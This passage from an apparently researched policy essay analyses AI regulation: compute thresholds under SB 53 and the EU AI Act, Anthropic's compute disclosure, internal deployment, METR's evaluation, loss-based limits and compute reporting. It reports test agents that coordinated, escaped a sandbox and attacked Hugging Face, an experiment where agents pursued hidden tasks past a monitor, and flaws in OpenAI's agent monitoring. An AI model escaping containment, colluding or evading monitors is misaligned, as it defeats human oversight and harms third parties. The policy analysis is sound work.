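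SB 53 also counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones. Two developers could run the same chips at full speed for the same number of weeks, one at 8-bit precision and the other at 16-bit, and report totals more than four times apart. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 allow a 30 percent margin of error, so an honest developer near the threshold could report a figure on either side of it.

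### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of that year, used about half as many. The threshold was lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies training models above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their models' parameters and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

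In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly, and estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to file them. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Another rule from late in Biden's term, the AI Diffusion Framework, used 10²⁶ to decide which models needed export controls. The Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

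The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

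SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a fixed definition with no such exceptions. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, according to the National Law Review. The strictest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

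An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general change by regulation which developers were covered. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers replaced that power with a yearly report in which the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

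New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million worth of compute, and also models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. The distillation clause addressed the small model in the example above. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

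Congress has not replaced Biden's threshold. The White House is using other means, and its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Falling compute for the same ability

A fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to capability over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single scale, which allowed them to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. If a given ability takes C₀ operations now, it will take

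C₀ / 6ᵗ

after t years. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ a year after that. It would pass below the EU's line in about 15 months.

Heim and Koessler foresaw this problem but thought the link between compute and risk might weaken gradually. To keep SB 53's threshold at the same level of ability, California would have to cut it tenfold every 15 months, or about sixfold a year. That is hard for a legislature to keep up with when it receives one report a year.

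The sixfold figure is an average over many tests, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability may fall at a different rate. Distillation may also account for some of the gain, since a small model looks more efficient when its teacher's compute isn't counted. This omission matters to someone studying algorithms but hardly to a regulator, because the small model falls below the threshold either way.

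Whether the threshold should be lowered depends on its purpose. It should fall as efficiency improves if it marks a fixed level of danger, but if it marks the limit of the government's knowledge, as in Hadfield's proposed register, it should follow the most capable models. For most of the past decade, that would have meant raising it, because the compute used to train leading models grew four- or fivefold a year.

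### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which put them below California's threshold (Kaplan, 2026). Many used considerably less. The totals cover reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining, according to the LessWrong thread. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, added that outside estimates had typically been too high. His article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is mainly about a different measure, a model's error at predicting text.

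Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote about the consequences for regulation the same day, in a post that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish argued that compute had predicted the pace of progress less well than people expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. AI now does some of the research on those algorithms, so progress could speed up even if training runs stop growing. He still considers compute an important resource, but wants regulators to also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

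Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. If he is right, the company is arguing against its own short-term interest. He also acknowledged that publishing the figures had a competitive downside.

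The disclosure is strong evidence that a 10²⁶ line misses capable models, since one frontier model below the line is enough to show this. It is weaker evidence about the whole industry, because Anthropic does not know its competitors' figures. The word "most" also allows for exceptions, and Nesov guesses that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, are above the line. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53, but the law does not require transparency reports for its models below the line.

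The thread also discusses international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. Its author, backslashN, fears that clusters too small to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guesses that the first Fable 5 model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take about 10²⁶. The actual figures are secret, and Nesov had to revise an earlier guess after the disclosure.

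### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a supposedly secure internal environment and attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had communicated and cooperated beforehand. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). McCandlish blames the compute threshold for the law's failure to cover the incident.

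He may be right, but SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident only if it passes two tests. The first is compute, because the law covers only incidents involving a frontier model. If OpenAI's agents ran on models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, nothing they did was reportable. The second test is harm. Loss of control over a frontier model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a computer break-in rarely does. Deception counts without an injury if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls and the behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but tests designed to provoke such deception are exempt. The attack could therefore have failed the second test whatever the models' compute. Leading developers usually keep their compute figures secret, so outsiders cannot easily check the first.

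State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 had the same 10²⁶ threshold, plus a minimum training cost of $100 million, so it would have missed any model that SB 53 missed on compute. But it defined incidents more broadly, including cases where a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Wiener's complaint therefore makes more sense if SB 53's harm test was the obstacle than if its compute threshold was.

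In his veto message, Newsom criticized SB 1047 for focusing on the largest and most expensive models. He warned that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state published recommendations from a review that Hadfield and three other experts had advised. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies among them. Wider reporting would address the harm test, and standards for every company would make the compute threshold matter less. If the harm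 test was the obstacle, a 10²⁵ threshold alone would not have made OpenAI report the attack.

### Smaller developers and the number of models

Lowering the threshold would bring in more developers. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that the burden would fall on smaller companies. If an Nvidia H100 chip runs at 40 percent of full speed and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $140 million and 10²⁵ cost roughly $14 million. Salaries and failed experiments add to both totals, but many more companies can raise $14 million than $140 million. Computation also gets cheaper over time, so a fixed threshold gradually covers developers with less money.

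The objection is stronger against the EU's threshold, which has no revenue test, than against Anthropic's proposal for large developers. A startup below the revenue threshold in California's SB 53 would avoid the heaviest duties even if its model used far more than 10²⁵ operations. But revenue is also a proxy, and it can miss well-funded labs that sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. A company with no sales would not count as a large developer under SB 53, however big its models were.

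In 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast that many more models would exceed both thresholds. According to the estimates they used, developers had publicly released about 30 models above 10²⁵ operations and two above 10²⁶ as of April that year. They assumed that total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would divide it between large and small models much as they had from 2017 to 2023. Their 90 percent ranges for the end of 2028 were 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ (median 81).

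Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar conclusions by projecting investment, chip prices and the length of training runs. It identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶. In its median case, about 30 models would exceed that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its other scenarios ranged from 10 to 80 for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030, depending mostly on how much companies invested and how many of them trained models near the frontier.

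Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's public estimates of training compute. If outsiders have overestimated the compute used for other developers' models, as they did for Claude, some of the models they placed above 10²⁶ belong between the two thresholds. The counts for California's threshold would then be too high, while those for the EU's would change much less. Both forecasts also leave out models that companies never reveal. They count models, but a regulator's workload depends partly on how many companies build them. Epoch AI counts all versions trained from the same base model as one model, whereas a law might require separate paperwork for each version.

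Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Under this rule, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a number steady enough for regulators to plan their staffing around. But a developer could not be sure before training that the rule would cover its model, because that would depend on how much compute its competitors use, which they keep secret. California has told its Department of Technology to aim for early certainty, and a moving threshold fits badly with that aim.

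### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose using training compute only to pick out models for closer examination. Regulators would then use tests of the models' abilities to decide which safeguards to require. Much of the criticism of compute as a crude measure of risk therefore does not apply to their proposal, because they never claimed that compute measures danger. If a model above the threshold is harmless, its developer has to submit a notification and complete some testing, after which officials can reduce the developer's duties.

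Missing a harmful model below the threshold is a worse error, because that model never reaches the second stage. Anthropic's disclosure therefore counts against a 10²⁶ filter, since it shows that frontier models can fall below it. It counts less strongly against a 10²⁵ filter, or against the general idea of starting with compute. Heim and Koessler expected regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures, such as a model's abilities or its number of users.

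Those alternatives don't work early in training, because a model has no users before release and its developer can test its abilities only after much of the training is done. "Effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for better algorithms, would correct for the decline directly, but someone would have to measure each developer's efficiency, and companies protect that information. The EU's arrangement seems better suited to the problem than California's, because the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold without waiting for a change in the law, though it must first learn that the model exists and what it can do.

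### Whether developers bunch below the line

A model can fall below a threshold for other reasons, so its position alone is not evidence that the developer was avoiding the threshold. Bunching would leave a cluster just under the line and a gap just above it, as in the French firms' declared headcounts. Anthropic's figures do not have that pattern, as far as Kaplan describes them. A company trying only to avoid 10²⁶ operations would have no reason to stop well short of that number. Using fewer operations also saves developers money, so they would have pursued efficiency even without SB 53.

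Developers may have little incentive to bunch below the threshold now. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer can't easily evade a compute threshold, because less training generally makes a model worse. SB 53's reports also cost a large company little compared with a $140 million training run. A law that required government approval above the threshold would give developers a much stronger reason to stay below it, and as algorithms improve, they would give up less performance by doing so.

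Public estimates are too rough to settle the question. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Claude Opus 4 series, and after the disclosure he considered a figure about four times lower. Errors of that size would hide a cluster between, for example, 9 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. A researcher would need the developers' own totals, with dates, for models from before and after SB 53 took effect. The comparison would be much more informative if California lowered its threshold to 10²⁵. Bunching would then produce a new cluster just below 10²⁵, while ordinary efficiency gains would continue to reduce training compute without leaving a gap at either threshold.

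Even a cluster of reported totals right below the threshold could come from how developers report compute rather than how much they use, as it mostly did with the French firms. A developer could classify some operations as work that the law does not clearly count, such as generating synthetic data, and report a lower total for the same model. Chip records would help expose this because they show how much computing the company did, however it classified the work.

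## Measuring AI development inside the companies

Duties triggered by a compute threshold can apply while a model is still in training, but many others start only when the developer releases it. By then the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months, which is called internal deployment. This use matters most when the staff are AI researchers, because they are then using the model to help build its successor.

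### Models at work before release

Companies say little about the models they have not released. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted the companies could release them safely. The most detailed evidence is about Anthropic and comes from the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Some METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October and collected the date on which each model became available to most employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers these dates one of the most useful details in the assessment.

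With those dates, METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. The newest internal models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one sudden jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue this. Including the internal models also raised the estimate of Anthropic's recent pace from about 1.7 times its earlier rate, the figure in one of the company's own documents, to about 1.9 times.

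California's SB 53 covers internal use only thinly. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but the law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so giving it to every employee doesn't count. Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law. These requirements apply only to models above the law's compute threshold, which excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026.

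The European Union's AI Act is ambiguous about models used only inside the company that develops them. Its preamble excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they are put on the market, but it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company and the Commission could therefore disagree about whether the act covers an unreleased model that the company's researchers rely on. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, commits them to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the full report on a model is due only when it is about to go on the market. Until then, the Commission may know from the developer's notice of training compute that the model exists, but not what the company is doing with it.

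### Why a company might hold a model back

If duties begin when a model is released, a company can postpone them by delaying the release. There is little sign so far that companies do this. SB 53's transparency report costs very little compared with the revenue from a leading model, so a company that delayed a release to avoid the report would lose more money than it saved.

Safety is a better-documented reason for withholding a model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Axios, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Safety is also the most flattering explanation a company could give. As Anthropic told Axios, keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

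Competition gives a company reasons both to release a model and to withhold it. A released model earns money, but rivals can study it and train their own models on its output. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, partly because the Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distill. A company that wants to protect its lead could withhold a model for the same reason, while its researchers continue to use it.

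A researcher could test whether rules affect how long models stay internal by comparing that time before and after a law takes effect, or for models above and below its threshold. That requires dates like the ones METR collected, which outsiders do not have for most companies. The dates would be worth collecting before Congress passes anything like the MONITOR Act, because a company that needed approval to release a model would have a much stronger reason to keep it internal than SB 53 gives it now.

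### A limit based on loss

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace the frontier". Lifland and colleagues take this to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed. Any such limit requires a metric, and on November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

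To measure it, a developer gives the model a text it has not trained on and records how much probability the model assigns to each token before seeing it. The loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is eᴸ, which in this case is 2, as if the model were choosing each time between two equally likely tokens.

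Pachocki sees a language model as a compressor, since a system that predicts text well can also store it in less space. He believes most surprising new abilities come from better compression. He published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on text from the company's own codebase. He acknowledged that competitors would learn from the figures where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

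Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes down as it works. He expected new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be.

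Training compute becomes a worse guide to a model's ability as algorithms improve. Loss has an advantage here because better pretraining algorithms lower it, however little compute they use. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who preferred loss to compute for this reason. However, an inspector can estimate compute from chip records, while checking a loss figure requires access to the model as it was before later training.

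### How to read OpenAI's curve

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about 0.156 a year after a break in the trend in February 2026, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio could be from four to ten, depending on how METR fits the lines.

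OpenAI would have needed about 11 months to move from 0.70 to 0.68 at the older rate, but would need less than seven weeks at the newer one. Companies that wanted to stop somewhere in that range would have to agree on the limit and how to check it before any of them got there.

The speedup might mean that AI has begun to accelerate pretraining research, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, argues for considering a more ordinary explanation first. It suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, was the first to benefit from all the research done in that time. The company then had spare computing power for several larger runs in quick succession. This fits the flat part of the curve, since Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. This explanation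 makes the curve weaker evidence that AI is speeding up research. It doesn't weaken the case for a limit, because a company that is catching up would pass 0.70 just as fast.

The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artifact. No matching break appears in broader measures of ability, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. METR researchers have suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. Techkoll describes this as a hypothesis, in a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports.

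### What loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4. He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and called loss an excellent research tool. But he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it covers only pretraining, and reinforcement learning afterward can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

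oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic graded a rival's models on its own scale, so the exact scores deserve some caution, but Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining were becoming less effective as companies turned to other methods, such as having models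 reason at length before answering.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the loss figure. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) summarizes his argument that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer could easily do badly on a particular text on purpose. Researchers have been able to trust loss partly because nobody had a reason to make it look bad. A limit would give developers that reason, so the measure's good record so far doesn't show how reliable it would be under one.

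The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted the same shift of effort for teachers, but here the unmeasured work may also be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技. It remains uncertain how much riskier this training is than pretraining. Qualitative arguments still dominate the subject, so Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic also worries that companies could spend a pause finding better ways to train and then move ahead quickly once it ended.

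These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose one. Kaplan's alternative is to track loss together with the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. If a limit applied as soon as any one of these measures crossed its threshold, an acceptable loss would not have been enough for o3 to pass. The two companies seem to disagree more about how much weight to give loss than about whether to use it.

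### Comparing two companies' figures

A shared limit also has to mean the same thing at every company. Developers cut text into tokens in different ways, and this alone can change the loss. Suppose two models read the same passage of 1,000 characters. The first divides it into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 1.2 nats, the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms. The second divides it into 375 tokens and averages 0.8. Their total losses are

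250 × 1.2 = 300 nats

375 × 0.8 = 300 nats.

The models predicted the passage equally well, but the second looks a third better per token. If the limit were 1.0 per token, the second company would already have crossed it, while the first could continue.

Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would restrict Anthropic first. OpenAI researchers answered that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right that the arithmetic is easy. Dividing each model's total loss by the 1,000 characters gives 0.3 nats per character for both. Without that correction, a company could raise its per-token loss by switching to longer tokens.

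The choice of text is harder to correct for. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, and any model will do better on a repetitive codebase than on a varied one. According to oaoage, only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. METR has tried this comparison. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

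Testing every company's model on the same text would allow a direct comparison, but if the text were public, developers might train on it, deliberately or not, and their models would then predict it well because they had already seen it. An outside body could keep the text secret and run every company's model on it. The body would still have to decide how much of the text should be code, fiction or chemistry, and any mixture would favor some companies' models over others.

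### AI-led research and the oversight of agents

Anthropic also publishes measures of how much of its research AI leads, how it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this estimate.

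A rise that steep probably reflects a real change, but the level depends on the unit counted and the definition of "led". Suppose AI leads 80 tasks that take an hour each, and people lead 20 tasks that take 40 hours each. AI has led 80 percent of the tasks, but those tasks account for only about 9 percent of the hours. Deciding who led a task also takes judgment. A researcher who rejects nine of Claude's ten plans and approves the last might reasonably claim to have led the work.

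Experiments on the same question have also had problems. METR had been running a trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, which randomly assigned whether a developer could use AI on each task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that this method became unreliable because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. The true effect was therefore probably larger than the measured one. This is displacement without any regulator, since the work AI affected most was also the most likely to be left out of the study.

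Figures on oversight have a different weakness, which is that the share of agents' actions reviewed by a person or a monitoring system doesn't measure how often the reviewer notices a problem. In another of METR's experiments, agents pursued a hidden second task while a different model watched them, and the monitor's accuracy depended on how capable it was relative to the agent. A company could therefore review every action in both January and June and be worse protected in June, if its agents had improved faster than its monitors. In 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

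### Reporting how companies divide their compute

How a company uses its compute is some evidence of its priorities, and is harder to misrepresent than a statement of intent. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report this use. For every job on its chips, the company would record the hours used, the type of chip, who ran the job, and the model and data involved. It would convert hours on different chips into one unit, and people and AI would together sort the jobs into categories. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals with an estimate of the error, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would check the result.

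In their invented example, 66 percent of compute goes to work that makes AI more capable. Under an agreement to slow down, this falls to 20 percent, and serving customers takes 51 percent. A company could keep its chips busy and earn money from them while developing new models more slowly.

The categories are the weak point because much safety work also makes models more capable. An engineer who fixes a flaw that lets a model cheat in a training environment makes the model safer, but the model also learns more from the corrected environment. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety, and they admit that a precise definition is hard to give.

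In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set two requirements that a definition must meet: restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies rename or rearrange their work to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project. Counting everything an AI company does would meet these requirements, but Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition so that companies can still use their remaining compute for safety research and for giving outsiders access to their models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

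That preference makes relabeling harder, but they would have to watch its effect on safety research. Under a cap, the engineer's repair would use compute that could otherwise go to training a stronger model, and a company in a hurry might choose the stronger model. A narrower definition would protect the repair but would give every team a reason to describe its project as safety research.

A company might also misclassify work or do some of it outside what the log covers. Dean and Larsen think their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown once companies had strong reasons to get around it, though they estimate that further checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. They want companies to report through a channel with penalties for false statements, starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. They expect a chief executive who could be liable for the figures to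 check them more carefully.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Much of what METR learned at Anthropic would not have fitted on a form. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's faster progress. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and that most of its team concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A regulator who asked each company for a single figure on "speedup from AI" might well have received the staff's estimate of 12 times.

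Resident evaluators can pick up some of the local knowledge that Scott called metis, such as which experiments people had been skipping and why. They can ask more than one person what a number leaves out. This makes them less dependent on one guide than the detective in *Witness*, but the company still decides what they can access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, although METR's staff, unlike bank examiners, are there at the company's invitation.

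Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It gives other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI made agreements in November with the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

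The assessment at Anthropic shows that such access can reveal a lot but can easily be cut back. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The company could decline individual requests. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. That division is one of three things Anthropic publishes measures of, and an outside check would have made its figures more credible.

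METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions, a worry that a government inspector with a legal right to enter would not have.

### The redacted evidence

METR published its assessment on November 5. Its central estimate was that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The team attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

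Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and tell readers where a redaction mattered, but it could not reveal the redacted information.

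The public part of the case rests largely on AECI scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Under other reasonable assumptions the ratio could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and it was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Responding to the assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) suggested that Anthropic may simply have repeated what happened at OpenAI a year earlier. OpenAI's pace of progress had roughly doubled in 2024, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the speedup in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. The redacted material could include evidence that might settle the question, so outsiders have to trust METR or withhold judgment.

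METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described AI's speedup of its research as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup. The public description summarized the central estimate fairly but left out the company's doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early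 warning threshold.

Some secrecy is reasonable if the details would help competitors speed up, because publishing them could worsen the risk METR was assessing. But a company's view of what it can reveal may change quickly. METR had seen metrics on Anthropic's pretraining but could publish little about them. A month later, after OpenAI had published a loss curve, Anthropic released one too.

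## Model cards and transparency reports

METR's evaluators could question Anthropic's staff, but most people who buy, study or regulate AI models depend on documents the developers write. The usual format is the model card, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed as a one- or two-page record to accompany each released model. Developers of the most advanced models now publish much longer system cards, and California and the European Union have made some of this documentation compulsory.

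### The original card

Mitchell and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, were responding to failures that came to light only after companies had deployed models. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that computer vision systems had disproportionately high error rates for darker-skinned women. Average accuracy can hide such a gap. Suppose a model is right on 99 percent of 900 lighter-skinned faces and 70 percent of 100 darker-skinned faces. Its overall accuracy is (891 + 70) / 1,000, or about 96 percent, and a buyer who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect the gap.

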